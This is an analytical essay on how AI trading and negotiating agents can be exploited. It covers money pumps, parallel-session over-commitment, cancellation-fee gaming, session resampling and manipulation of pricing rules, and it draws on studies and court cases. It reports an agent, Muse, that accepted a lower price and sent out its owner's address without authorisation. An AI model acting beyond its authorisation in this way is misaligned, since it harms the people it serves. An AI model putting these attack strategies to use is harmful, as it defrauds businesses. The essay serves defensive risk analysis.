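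Everyone in the laboratory who made separate choices had both on the same sheet of paper, with an instruction to examine both before answering. Seeing both choices was not enough to prevent dominated combinations, but seeing the sums was. For a company, this suggests that showing an agent the combined result of accepting the next deal may help it more than listing its other open deals. In another of the survey's puzzles, however, 29 percent still chose the dominated option after seeing the totals, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on totals. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this result.

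Their test can show that someone isn't adding the choices up, but it reveals little about people who avoid the trap. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2020) designed experiments that could classify each person by how they bracket choices. Participants made five decisions. Some had two parts, and only the total from both parts counted. When the same part appears in more than one decision, a narrow bracketer makes the same choice in that part each time, while a broad bracketer considers the total and changes the choice when the other part changes.

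In one task, participants divided money between two strangers in two parts. Broad bracketers gave the strangers $14 and $2 in the first part and $0 and $12 in the second, so each stranger received $14 in total. Their choice would have seemed unfair to anyone who saw only the first part. Narrow bracketers split the $16 in that part almost evenly, at $7.75 and $8.25 on average.

Across three experiments on investing, sharing and shopping, narrow bracketing best described 74 percent of participants, broad bracketing 13 percent and an intermediate model 6 percent. In the shopping task, narrow bracketers earned $1.34 less on average from the two-part decisions. When Ellis and Freeman encouraged people in a follow-up to look at both parts, more of them did, but the share who bracketed broadly hardly rose. About a quarter of the narrow bracketers in one group had seen enough information to work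 out the total but hadn't used it.

Neither of these studies included an adversary, but experimental economists have tried to arbitrage people directly. They reasoned that a narrow bracketer who will pay more for a thing in one setting than in another will buy it at a high price in the first and sell it at a low price in the second, even when both choices are offered at once.

In the first experiment, 929 online workers were recruited for a tedious decoding job. Some chose between decoding 15 sequences for $6 and 30 sequences for a larger sum. They wanted an average of $2.88 for the extra 15. Others faced the same totals but were told that 15 sequences and $2 were already settled and that they were choosing only about the rest. This group wanted an average of $2.07 for the extra 15. Since the work and the possible earnings were the same, the wording alone lowered the price by 81 cents.

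In a second experiment, the economists tried to arbitrage each participant. When the price difference came from varying the amounts of money, 50.3 percent of participants behaved as narrow bracketers and 14.6 percent as broad ones. When it came from a departure from expected utility, the balance reversed, with 13.6 percent narrow and 46.3 percent broad. An adversary who plans to exploit narrow bracketing therefore has to find the right kind of price difference, at least against people who, unlike a company's sessions, can see both choices.

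An agent that stops bracketing narrowly may still neglect correlation. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk* (Zhang, 2021) distinguishes the two mistakes. A narrow bracketer may understand how two risks are linked but still choose as if each stood alone, while someone who neglects correlation considers all the risks together but treats linked ones as independent. A freight agent with a complete list of its fifty ferry contracts could neglect correlation by reasoning that fifty separate loads are unlikely to all be late on the same day.

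### Tests of language models

According to Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper observe in *Dutch books and money pumps* (2025) that language models have circular preferences and conflicting probabilities, and that money pumps and Dutch books can exploit them directly. Other researchers have measured how common circular preferences are, and their results for simple cycles are fairly reassuring.

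*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now old models, with experiments originally designed to detect cycles in human choices. The models mostly avoided cycles. The exceptions were all chat or instruct versions, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Companies would normally build agents on this kind of model.

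Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve newer models to choose between investments described by their average return and risk. The models had perfect or nearly perfect scores for avoiding preference cycles, and they rejected options with both a lower average return and higher risk.

Economists have a stricter test for choices made under a budget. Suppose a truck costs $200 and a loading crew costs $100 one day, and the agent books two trucks and one crew for the following month. On another day the prices are reversed, and it books one truck and two crews. It spends $500 each time, although the other bundle would have cost only $400. The first choice implies that it prefers two trucks and one crew, and the second implies the opposite. An adversary who could trade on both days would buy each bundle on the day it cost $400 and sell it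 to the agent on the day it cost $500, for a total profit of $200. Money-pump indices measure how much an adversary could extract this way.

A more common score, the critical cost efficiency index, is 1 when the choices contain no such conflict beyond exact ties, and 0.8 for these two bookings. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) found averages above 0.997 for GPT-3.5, better than people in comparable experiments. But those tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so conflicts had little chance to appear. Andrews also reports that Wen (2025) found substantially less consistency when the prompt assigned a model a specialist role, such as economist or biotechnology expert. A freight company might create conflicts by giving its agent one persona for shippers and another for hauliers.

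Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on four conditions that together make an agent's choices equivalent to maximising expected utility. The agent must be able to compare any two options, have no cycles in its preferences, not let a tiny change in probability overturn a clear preference, and keep its preference between two gambles when each is mixed with the same third one. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering met these conditions more often than models that didn't. An agent that fails a condition doesn't automatically lose money. As the forum post *there are no coherence theorems* notes, the underlying theorem isn't about exploitation, so linking a failure to exploitation requires a separate money-pump argument.

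Attitudes to risk matter more for the traps that need no cycle. Tak and colleagues found that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, stayed close to maximising average money when given a neutral prompt. Such a model would turn down the sure $2.40 because the gamble is worth $2.50 on average. But Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were averse to risk, to differing degrees. They required each model to answer with a single token, roughly one word, which left no room for visible reasoning and may explain part of the difference. Rabin and Weizsäcker's argument about linked gambles implies that a cautious agent can lose by handling each deal separately, even if its caution never varies.

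The risk premium may also vary with the tone of the conversation. When Tak and colleagues added mild fear to the prompt, the model almost never gambled, and when they added anger, it sometimes gambled against the odds. An adversary who could produce these two effects in separate sessions would have the two different risk premiums that the theorem requires. However, Tak and colleagues wrote the emotions into the prompt themselves, so it is unclear whether a customer's messages could have the same effect.

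Buchanan and Foster found the models weakest at ignoring irrelevant changes. Moving an option to another place in the list could change the value a model put on it, and so could adding a third option that was plainly worse. Usually this altered only the strength of a preference, but it affected actual choices when two options were nearly equal. An adversarial broker could therefore look for two hauliers that the agent rates almost equally. If the agent preferred whichever came first, the broker could move the company back and forth between them by changing the order, collecting a small fee each time, even though the ranking behind the agent's choices contained no cycle.

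The broker can also exploit randomness in the agent's answers. Language models usually draw their answers at random from a set of probabilities, so the same question can get different answers in different sessions. Suppose that, with the fee included, the agent picks the haulier it prefers 90 percent of the time. The broker proposes the unwelcome swap in new sessions until one accepts, which takes ten attempts on average. The swap back takes one or two. The broker collects two fees for about eleven requests and pays nothing for the refusals. This is an inference from how models produce answers, and it assumes that nobody at the company is counting the refusals.

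*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on sets of moral dilemmas that varied in severity and order of presentation. In 36 of the 60 sets of choices, a model's more frequent answers fitted a single ranking of moral principles. The model followed that ranking at least nine times out of ten on every pair of options in only 8 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, fitting a single ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. Choices between prices, as in freight contracts, may well be steadier than choices in moral dilemmas. Still, the difference from the investment results fits the view in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) that such findings depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, and don't establish that a language model has stable preferences. A company would learn more by testing its own agent on its own contracts, with the options in different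 orders and each question in a fresh session.

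## Promising more than can be delivered in parallel negotiations

An agent with coherent prices and well-ordered preferences can still promise too much. The freight agent did this as a seller when it promised one warehouse dock to three customers, and it can do the same as a buyer. Suppose the company has one load to move and needs one truck by tonight. Five copies of its agent each bargain with a different haulier, under instructions to close a deal if they can. If three succeed, the company has hired three trucks for one load.

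*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) studies a seller who bargains with several buyers at once, none of whom can see the other conversations. It describes this situation as very common in business and notes that firms are using language models to handle it at scale.

### Counting the surplus agreements

Let m be the number of sessions and q the chance that each one ends in a deal, and assume that the outcomes are independent. The average number of deals is mq. The company can use one deal if there is at least one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. The average number of surplus agreements is the difference:

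mq − [1 − (1 − q)^m]

With five sessions and a 40 percent chance of success in each, the average number of deals is 2. The chance that all five sessions fail is 0.6^5, or about 8 percent, so the company finds a truck 92 percent of the time. That leaves an average of 2 − 0.92 = 1.08 surplus deals. The chance of exactly one deal is 5 × 0.4 × 0.6^4, or 26 percent, so the chance of two or more is 66 percent.

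| Sessions | Chance of at least one deal | Average surplus agreements | Chance of two or more deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 percent | 0 | 0 percent |
| 2 | 64 percent | 0.16 | 16 percent |
| 5 | 92 percent | 1.08 | 66 percent |
| 10 | 99 percent | 3.01 | 95 percent |

Going from five sessions to ten makes the company only 7 percentage points more likely to find a truck, but it nearly triples the surplus.

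Hauliers' decisions are often linked, which makes matters worse. They may all have idle trucks on a quiet day and none on a busy one. In the extreme case, all five accept or all five refuse. The company still makes two deals on average, but it now hires five trucks 40 percent of the time and none the rest of the time, so the average surplus rises to 1.6.

### How many sessions are worth opening

Xu and Zhu treat surplus agreements as one cost among several. In their model, a buyer has already accepted a customer's order, needs one unit from a seller and has time for a single round of negotiation. The buyer chooses how many sessions to open and sets one price cap for all of them. Each seller has a private minimum price and accepts if the cap is at least that high. If S is the chance that at least one seller accepts, the buyer's average profit is

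(V − b)S − L(1 − S) − κm − δ(mq − S)

The four terms are:

- (V − b)S is the gain from filling the order. V is what the filled order is worth before paying the seller, and b is the cap, which the model assumes the buyer pays in full.
- L(1 − S) is the loss from failing to fill it, where L is the cost of letting the customer down.
- κm is the cost of running the sessions, at κ each.
- δ(mq − S) is the cost of surplus agreements, at δ each.

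Xu and Zhu's main example becomes a plausible freight order if its units stand for thousands of dollars. The order is worth $1,400 to the company, failing to fill it costs $200, each negotiating session costs $10 and each surplus agreement costs $50. The minimum prices of the twenty available hauliers are spread evenly between about $480 and $1,520. The best plan is to open thirteen sessions with a price cap of $648. Each haulier then has only a 16 percent chance of accepting, but the company has a 90 percent chance of filling the order. On average, the company gains $675 from filled orders and loses $20 to failures, $130 to sessions and $60 to surplus agreements, which leaves a profit of $465.

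This plan produces about 1.2 surplus agreements per order, and two or more hauliers accept on 64 percent of orders. A well-run buyer would therefore over-promise on most orders and consider the $60 worth spending.

An extra session helps only if all the others fail and it succeeds, which happens with probability q(1 − q)^m when m sessions are already open. If another session has succeeded, the extra one can only add to the surplus. At a fixed cap, the value of one more session is therefore

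(V + L + δ − b)q(1 − q)^m − κ − δq

The first part shrinks by the same proportion with each added session, while the costs at the end stay the same, so the buyer should stop adding sessions once the total is no longer positive. At the $648 cap, the second session adds about $117 to average profit and the thirteenth adds less than $2. A fourteenth would lose money, although seven more hauliers are available.

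The best cap also depends on the number of sessions. With a single session, the company should offer up to about $1,040, which gives it a 54 percent chance of acceptance and an average profit of $92. With thirteen, it should offer no more than $648. Raising the cap costs the company more on every order it fills, but helps only when every haulier would have refused the lower offer, which becomes rarer as sessions are added. A higher cap also produces more duplicates. Xu and Zhu prove that the best cap never rises with the number of sessions, provided that each further increase in the chance of acceptance costs at least as much as the last.

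In the proposed system, language models negotiate, but separate software checks each action before it takes effect. The software blocks any price above the cap and allows at most one binding purchase. The $50 remains in the formula because the check can't undo everything. For example, two sellers may finalise at nearly the same moment, or a tentative acceptance may prove legally binding.

Xu and Zhu compared their method with simpler policies in 1,944 simulated markets, measuring profit relative to cancelling the order immediately. The best single-session plan earned 61 percent as much as their method, setting the cap at the average market price earned 73 percent, and opening a session with every seller earned 86 percent.

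Correlated decisions among sellers reduced the buyer's earnings far more than errors in estimating sellers' minimum prices did. In a market with slightly more varied prices, planning from only 25 past examples of those minimums cost the buyer about $69 per order on average. In the same market, a fourteen-session plan earned $519 when sellers were independent but only $42 when their decisions were strongly correlated. A planner that accounted for the correlation opened four sessions with a higher cap and earned $169.

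### Accepting in order to be cancelled

The sellers in this model accept any price that covers their minimum, without considering what they might gain from a cancellation. Xu and Zhu's δ is also a general cost, which can include administrative work and lost reputation. If δ is instead a $50 fee that the company pays to each haulier it turns away after a deal, a haulier with no truck has a reason to accept.

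Suppose one such haulier is among the thirteen, and the company keeps one of its deals at random. The company turns the haulier away 57 percent of the time, which earns the haulier an average of $29 per attempt. The other 43 percent of the time, the haulier has to deliver. If it must hire a truck for $1,000 to fulfil a $648 contract, it loses $352, or an average of $151 per attempt, so the trick loses money overall. But if it can withdraw for $50 instead, it gains about $7 per attempt. It breaks even when withdrawing costs about $67. A company that pays for its own cancellations but lets hauliers withdraw free therefore gives them an incentive to try this.

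An adversary with several accounts can do better. Suppose it holds nine of the thirteen conversations under different names and accepts in all of them. If the company keeps one of these deals, the adversary collects eight fees, or $400, and loses $352 on the delivery. If the company keeps someone else's deal, the adversary collects nine fees, or $450. It therefore makes at least $48. If it holds all thirteen conversations, it collects $600 in fees and makes $248 after hiring a truck. The company is then left with $22 on an order from which it expected $465.

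Raising δ, the cost of a surplus agreement, won't solve this alone. In Xu and Zhu's simulations, increasing that cost from zero to $200 reduces the best number of sessions from fifteen to nine, which is sensible when sellers are honest. But if the $200 is a fee, it also attracts more false acceptances, so q is no longer a fixed property of the market.

False acceptances could also distort later plans. Xu and Zhu's system estimates the chance of acceptance from its record of earlier negotiations. If many hauliers in that record accepted $648 without having a truck, the planner will overestimate the chance of acceptance at that price and set the next cap lower. More of the honest hauliers will then refuse. Nobody appears to have tested this attack on a real purchasing system, but the fee creates the incentives for it.

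### When the agent needs both of two things

Parallel sessions can also leave a company with too few agreements. Suppose a customer will pay $1,500 to have a machine delivered to an island. The delivery requires both a truck and a place on the ferry, and the company expects to pay $600 for each and make $300. It assigns one session to hire the truck and another to book the ferry, and neither purchase is refundable.

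If each session has an 80 percent chance of getting its $600 price, both succeed 64 percent of the time and the company makes $300. Exactly one succeeds 32 percent of the time, and the company loses the $600 it has spent. On average, the company makes nothing, even though each session was likely to succeed and the order looked profitable.

A strategic counterparty makes the result worse. Suppose the agent has already booked the truck and reveals this to the ferry operator by mentioning a driver waiting at the port. The operator has one place left and asks for $1,450. If the agent refuses, the company loses the $600 it spent on the truck. If the agent pays, the company spends $2,050 in total and loses $550, so paying is better. The operator could have asked for almost $1,500, and paying would still have been better.

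Auction theorists call this risk the exposure problem. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) illustrates it with a bidder for whom two items are worth 100 together and nothing apart. The bidder may end up with an item it can't use if it bids too aggressively, or give up a pair it values more than anyone else does if it bids too timidly.

Rivals can cause an agent to lose money without intending any harm. In an example from *Self-Confirming Price Prediction for Bidding in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions* (2012), an agent needs three goods that are worth 15 to it as a set, while each of its two rivals can use any one of them. The rivals take two of the goods for 7 and 4, and the agent pays 5 for the third, which is useless to it alone. The three prices add up to 16, more than the set is worth to the agent, so it would have stayed out of the auction if it had predicted them.

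Language models can recognise a related trap, which economists call hold-up, when they see the whole situation. In hold-up, one side spends money that pays off only if a later deal goes through, and the other side uses that deal to take the gains. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), one model played a seller that could spend 8 to adapt a product for a particular buyer, played by another model. The adaptation raised the product's value to the buyer from 10 to 22.

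When the seller could name the final price, every seller adapted the product and asked for 21 or 22. In another version, the buyer had an option to purchase an adapted product for 15. Adapting would then have earned the seller only 7, compared with about 10 for leaving the product unchanged, and no seller adapted it. The sellers protected themselves but did not make an improvement that was worth 12 and would have cost 8.

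These sellers knew all the rules of the game before they spent anything, but the session that hires the freight company's truck may have no information about the ferry negotiation, and so no reason to delay the booking. The company could instead book the scarcer item first, or make the truck booking conditional on getting a ferry place.

### Paying a known price to withdraw

The company would also be safer if it could cancel the truck for $100. It would then pay the ferry operator at most $1,000, because above that price it would lose less by canceling the truck and giving up the order. Its greatest loss would fall from $600 to $100.

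*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) studies contracts that allow this kind of decommitment. The contract states in advance what each side must pay to withdraw, and neither side has to give a reason. Sandholm and Lesser note that in automated negotiation, an agent can use such contracts to make offers to several counterparties when it needs only one, then withdraw from the extra deals. It can also start assembling a set of contracts and back out of the early ones if the later ones fall through. They report that Mitsubishi applied the idea to an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

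Their central example shows how a right to withdraw can help both sides. With the amounts multiplied by ten, the freight company might later find another truck at any price from $0 to $1,000, and the haulier might find another job paying anything from $0 to $1,100, with all amounts in each range equally likely. The company expects to pay $500 if it waits, and the haulier expects to earn $550, so no binding price would make both better off.

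The company and the haulier can agree on a price of $525 if the company may withdraw by paying a $300 penalty and the haulier by paying $200. The company withdraws if it finds a truck for less than $225, and the haulier withdraws if it gets a good enough offer. Including penalties, the company's average cost falls to about $458 and the haulier's average income rises to about $617.

The haulier stays in the contract unless its other offer exceeds about $870, even though some lower offers would leave it with more than the contract price. If it withdrew to take an $800 job, for example, it would have $600 after its $200 penalty, compared with the $525 it would get from the company. But in this version of the contract the haulier has to decide first, and there is a 22.5 percent chance that the company will then withdraw. If that happens, the haulier gets the $800 job and a $300 penalty payment.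 Waiting is therefore worth 0.225 × $1,100 + 0.775 × $525, or about $654, which is more than the $600 it would get by withdrawing.

Sandholm and Lesser regard this waiting as inefficient, since two parties may both stay in a contract that each would prefer to leave. An adversary can use the same calculation to collect penalties by finding an agent that is likely to withdraw, agreeing to a deal with it and waiting for it to do so.

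An agent running thirteen parallel sessions is very likely to withdraw from a deal, but the individual sessions may not account for this. Suppose a haulier offers one session a $10 discount in exchange for raising the company's cancellation penalty to $300. If the session operates as though it were the only one, it will expect to keep the deal and treat the discount as a $10 gain. But under the thirteen-session plan, the company cancels 57 percent of the deals its sessions make, so the new penalty costs it an average of $171 on that deal. A haulier who guesses that the company is running other sessions can therefore estimate the chance of cancellation better than the session can.

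Sandholm and Lesser's results on mistaken beliefs apply here. Sandholm and Lesser prove that when only one side might want to withdraw, an agent's mistaken beliefs may lead it to accept a contract that loses it money, but can't hurt the other side if that side's beliefs are accurate. The company can correct the mistake by telling each session how many others are open, or by setting the penalty centrally.

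A counterparty can also exploit the timing of the decision. If both sides may withdraw at the same deadline, each wants to announce its decision last. A counterparty that sees the company withdraw can declare that it had intended to stay, even if it was about to withdraw itself, and collect the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that each side send its decision encrypted and release the key only after receiving the other's encrypted decision.

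A penalty fixed in advance at least lets the agent know what withdrawing will cost. In the US government's radio spectrum auctions, bidders who withdrew a bid had to pay the difference if the item later sold for less. Sandholm and Lesser point out that this rule protected the seller's revenue, but bidders couldn't know the size of their penalty when they withdrew.

*Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* reports later simulations in which penalties that were low but above zero worked best. An and Lesser found that letting agents negotiate the penalty along with the price gave better results overall than setting it from outside. Both studies measured the combined benefit to all the agents, so a policy could do well on their measure while one agent lost money to another. An adversary that can negotiate the penalty has a second term to exploit. A safer penalty would cover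 no more than the costs the counterparty can prove, because a haulier that never had a truck would then collect nothing.

### When a promise binds the company

All these losses assume that the company must honour what its agent agreed to or pay for breaking it. The law on this is still developing, and the company's liability may depend on whether the other side claims it had a contract or only that the agent misled it.

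*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. According to another page on the site, customers could not apply after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had written.

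The tribunal rejected that argument, holding that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to give accurate information, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. The tribunal didn't decide that the chatbot had made a contract.

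An adversary would find it difficult to make a claim that depends on reasonable reliance. Someone who books three warehouse slots for one load, knowing there is only one dock, can hardly say they reasonably relied on all three promises. An honest customer who sent a truck to the warehouse would have a much stronger case.

A German appeal court reached a similar result in 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for false commercial statements its website chatbot made to consumers. The court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party. Like the Canadian case, this one concerned misleading information, so it doesn't settle whether a business must honor a deal its agent made.

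In January 2026, a Chinese court declined to enforce a promise made by a chatbot. A user named Liang had caught the chatbot giving wrong information about university admissions. City News Service reports that the chatbot insisted it was right, offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the court held that an AI system isn't a legal subject, can't act as anyone's agent or representative, and had not expressed the developer's intention by making the promise. Neither side appealed.

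That ruling may not help the freight company much. The developer offered a general chatbot that it had not set up to pay compensation, whereas the freight company deploys its agent specifically to quote prices and make bookings. The premise that software has no legal standing can also lead to the opposite result. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports a law firm's view that, because American courts can't order software to pay damages, a person or company must be responsible for an AI system's transactions.

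The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under the text published by UNCITRAL (2025), a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to take them, even if the result was unexpected. According to the official guide, attribution alone doesn't settle that person's liability, which other law governs.

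Under an optional article, the other party can't rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

A recent incident shows why the second condition matters. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* describes how Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's personal agent Muse manage conversations with buyers for a used keyboard. Robb says he had not authorised it to accept a lower price, but Muse accepted one and sent the buyer Robb's address. The buyer turned up, with no reason to think he had been dealing with software. No court has ruled on the sale. Under the model law, Muse's acceptance would count as Robb's, and the optional article would probably not release him, because the buyer had no way of knowing that anything was wrong.

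An adversary who deliberately collects conflicting promises has the required knowledge, so the second condition would often hold. The first is harder for the company to meet, because it set up separate sessions that could all promise the same dock, and a court might well conclude that it should have expected them to do so. The two late-delivery contracts are a further difficulty because the article concerns unexpected actions. The company had set the agent up to sell each contract at its quoted price, so only the combination was unexpected.

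The company has more control over its own terms. Parties can agree to override the model law's rules on attribution and on unexpected actions, and UNCITRAL gives the example of trading platforms' rules for reversing erroneous trades. The company could therefore state that no session's acceptance is binding until a central system with a shared record of reservations has confirmed it. Standard wording for automated contracts may also become available. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a May 2026 draft prepared for the European Law Institute, which had not yet approved it.

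## Trading algorithms whose quotes can be pushed around

A company can give every session the same record of past deals and still lose money if the agent reacts to that record badly. Many trading algorithms raise their price after a customer buys and lower it after a customer sells. Each change is sensible, since a purchase may mean that the price was too low. But some rules for changing the price let an adversary profit from what economists call a round trip, a series of trades that leaves the trader's holdings unchanged. The adversary buys, which pushes the price up, and then sells everything it bought at the higher price.

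In a simple example, an algorithm buys and sells any number of shares at a single quoted price, which starts at $100.00. The quote rises by $0.10 after each customer purchase and falls by $0.10 after each customer sale, whatever the size of the trade. The example ignores fees and the spread (the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices).

An adversary buys 10 shares ten times. Each purchase raises the quote by $0.10, so the adversary pays $100.00 a share the first time and $100.90 the last, for a total of $10,045. The adversary then sells all 100 shares in one trade at the new quote of $101.00, because a single trade lowers the quote only once, after the sale. The sale brings in $10,100, for a gain of $55.

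The freight company's agent could make the same mistake with late-delivery cover. Suppose it starts at $300 for a $1,000 contract, moves the price by $10 after each deal and buys contracts back at its current price. An adversary can buy one contract in each of ten sessions for a total of $3,450, then sell all ten back in a single session for $4,000. The agent loses $550 even though a shared record gives it the current price in every session.

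The adversary makes part of the $55 because the algorithm prices each trade at the quote from before that trade moves it. The algorithm could instead charge a price halfway between the quotes before and after each trade. The shares would then cost $10,050 and sell for $10,095, so the adversary would still make $45. To remove that profit, the algorithm also has to take trade size into account when it moves its quote. If the quote moves by $0.01 per share, the purchases still raise it to $101.00, but selling 100 shares returns it to $100.00. At the halfway price of $100.50, the sale brings in $10,050, the same amount the shares cost.

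### Why lasting price changes must be proportional to size

Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, proved that under fairly general conditions, only a proportional rule prevents profits from price manipulation. A trade's lasting effect on later prices must be proportional to its size, but its effect on its own price need not be.

Their proof gives a profitable round trip for each way of breaking the rule. If small trades move the price more per share than large ones, the adversary buys in small lots and sells in large ones, as in the $55 example. If large trades move it more per share, the adversary does the opposite. If purchases move the price more than sales of the same size, the adversary makes a run of purchases and then an equal run of sales. If sales move it more, the adversary sells first.

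A spread gives limited protection because the gain from pushing the price grows roughly with the square of the number of purchases, while the cost of the spread grows in proportion to that number. If the share-trading algorithm sells at $0.50 above its quote and buys at $0.50 below it, the adversary loses $45 with ten purchases of 10 shares each, but gains $10 with twenty and $420 with forty.

The theorem assumes that the adversary can trade any amount and has time to make enough trades. It also assumes that the pricing rule stays the same throughout and responds only to the volume traded, that news and other customers' orders are random and average out to zero, and that the adversary knows the rule but has no inside information about what the asset is worth. When other customers are trading, the adversary profits on average but can lose money on a single round trip.

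A proportional rule can also fail if the proportion changes over time. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl, each share traded moves the price by $1 in the first two periods and by nothing in the third. The price starts at $10, and a trader who buys one share in each of the first two periods pays $11 and then $12. Selling both shares at $12 in the third period leaves a profit of $1. A freight agent whose prices react strongly at night and barely move during busy hours would have the same weakness.

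Studies of financial markets usually find that a trade's effect on price grows roughly with the square root of the trade's size and fades over time. For years, researchers didn't know whether a model could have both features without allowing profitable round trips. Lee (2026) proved in *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models* that this depends on the order of the calculation.

Profitable round trips exist if the model takes the square root of the trading rate and then lets the resulting price changes fade. They don't exist if it keeps a running total of net purchases, gives older trades less weight, and then takes the square root of that total. The second result holds for the gradual fading that market studies report. Both results ignore trading costs. In the first model, a spread alone doesn't remove the profits if the adversary can trade at any speed, but a spread combined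 with a large enough cost on fast trading does.

An adversary may be able to exploit a pricing rule without knowing what the rule is. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained a program to trade by trial and error in a simulated market. In this market, a trade ten times as large had only about 1.26 times the lasting effect on price. The program had 21 steps to trade and had to end with no holdings.

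The program found profitable round trips, even with fairly little training data, as long as random price movements weren't too large. When these movements were moderate, it earned more than a conventional method that knew the form of the pricing rule and had to estimate only its parameters. The conventional method did better when the movements were small, and neither found a profit when they were very large. Tsaknaki and colleagues warn that a program rewarded only for profit may learn to manipulate prices even though nobody intended it to.

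### Larsen and Veiby against Timber Hill

In 2007 and 2008, two Norwegian day traders found a flaw of this kind in an algorithm that Timber Hill, a brokerage owned by the American company Interactive Brokers, used to trade on the Oslo stock exchange. The judgment of Norges Høyesterett (2012), Norway's Supreme Court, describes what happened but doesn't name the traders. AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, a reprint of a Financial Times report, identifies them as Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby.

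The two men, who didn't know each other, each noticed that in some rarely traded shares the algorithm moved its buying and selling prices after a trade of any size, even one that used up only part of its offer. According to Information Age, Larsen told a newspaper, "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves."

The traders first bought a fairly large block of shares at the algorithm's normal price. They then made several much smaller purchases, each of which raised the algorithm's prices. Once its buying price was high enough, they sold the shares back to it. Sometimes they did this in reverse, starting with sales. They usually finished within a few minutes, before other traders could interfere.

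Starting with a large block is more profitable than buying in equal lots. In the $55 example, the adversary could buy 91 shares at $100.00 and then nine more one at a time. The quote would still reach $101.00, but the gain would be $95.50. The terms were less favorable in the real trades, because Timber Hill's algorithm lowered its prices as the traders sold back in several lots.

Veiby made 243,000 kroner in 42 episodes and Larsen made 156,442 kroner in 30, before brokerage fees. That averages about 5,500 kroner an episode, although some episodes lost money. The exchange's monitoring system raised several alarms, and in March 2008 the exchange temporarily halted trading in one of the shares.

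In October 2010, Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave Veiby a 120-day suspended sentence and Larsen a 90-day one, and ordered them to give up 165,000 and 105,000 kroner respectively. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. In May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

The majority and the minority agreed that the trades fitted the law's definition of market manipulation, but disagreed about whether an unwritten exception applied. The majority decided that it did, giving weight to expert evidence that market professionals accepted the practice. It also noted that the men had traded openly, had done little harm to the wider market and had helped to remove an inefficiency, since Timber Hill stopped using the rule. The majority reasoned that a company might reasonably choose an imperfect algorithm and accept occasional losses,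 and that criminal law should be slow to stop other traders from adapting to it. The judge who wrote the leading opinion reached this conclusion with some doubt.

The minority thought the men's only purpose had been to create an artificial price and profit from it, and that they should have reported the flaw to the regulator. It argued that a human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, but the algorithm went on making the same mistake for months.

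The Timber Hill case is unusually direct evidence because real adversaries repeatedly made money by exploiting an automated quoter. However, Timber Hill's algorithm followed a fixed rule, and a language model that sets its own prices may be harder to predict. If a company gave such a model a fixed rule for changing prices after each sale, adversaries would have the same opportunity again.

### Quoine v. B2C2

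Automated traders can also reach extreme prices when nobody is pushing them. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned 13 trades on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine operated. Quoine's quoting program was responsible for about 98 percent of the exchange's market-making trades. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program, so the program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade Ether for Bitcoin.

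Six days later, few orders were left. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ether might be unable to repay it, so it bought Ether for them at the best available price. B2C2, a trading firm, had a program that normally based its prices on other traders' orders. With too few orders, the program used a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for 3,093 Bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 Bitcoin it would have received at the market rate.

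This wasn't a round trip, and B2C2 had not manipulated the quotes. Each program followed its instructions, and the extreme price came from the programs' combined behavior. A price cap on the automatic purchases would have prevented these trades.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable. Quoine had argued that the buyers were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 had exploited this. The court held that when programs always give the same output for the same input, what matters is what the programmer knew from the time of writing the program until the contract was formed.

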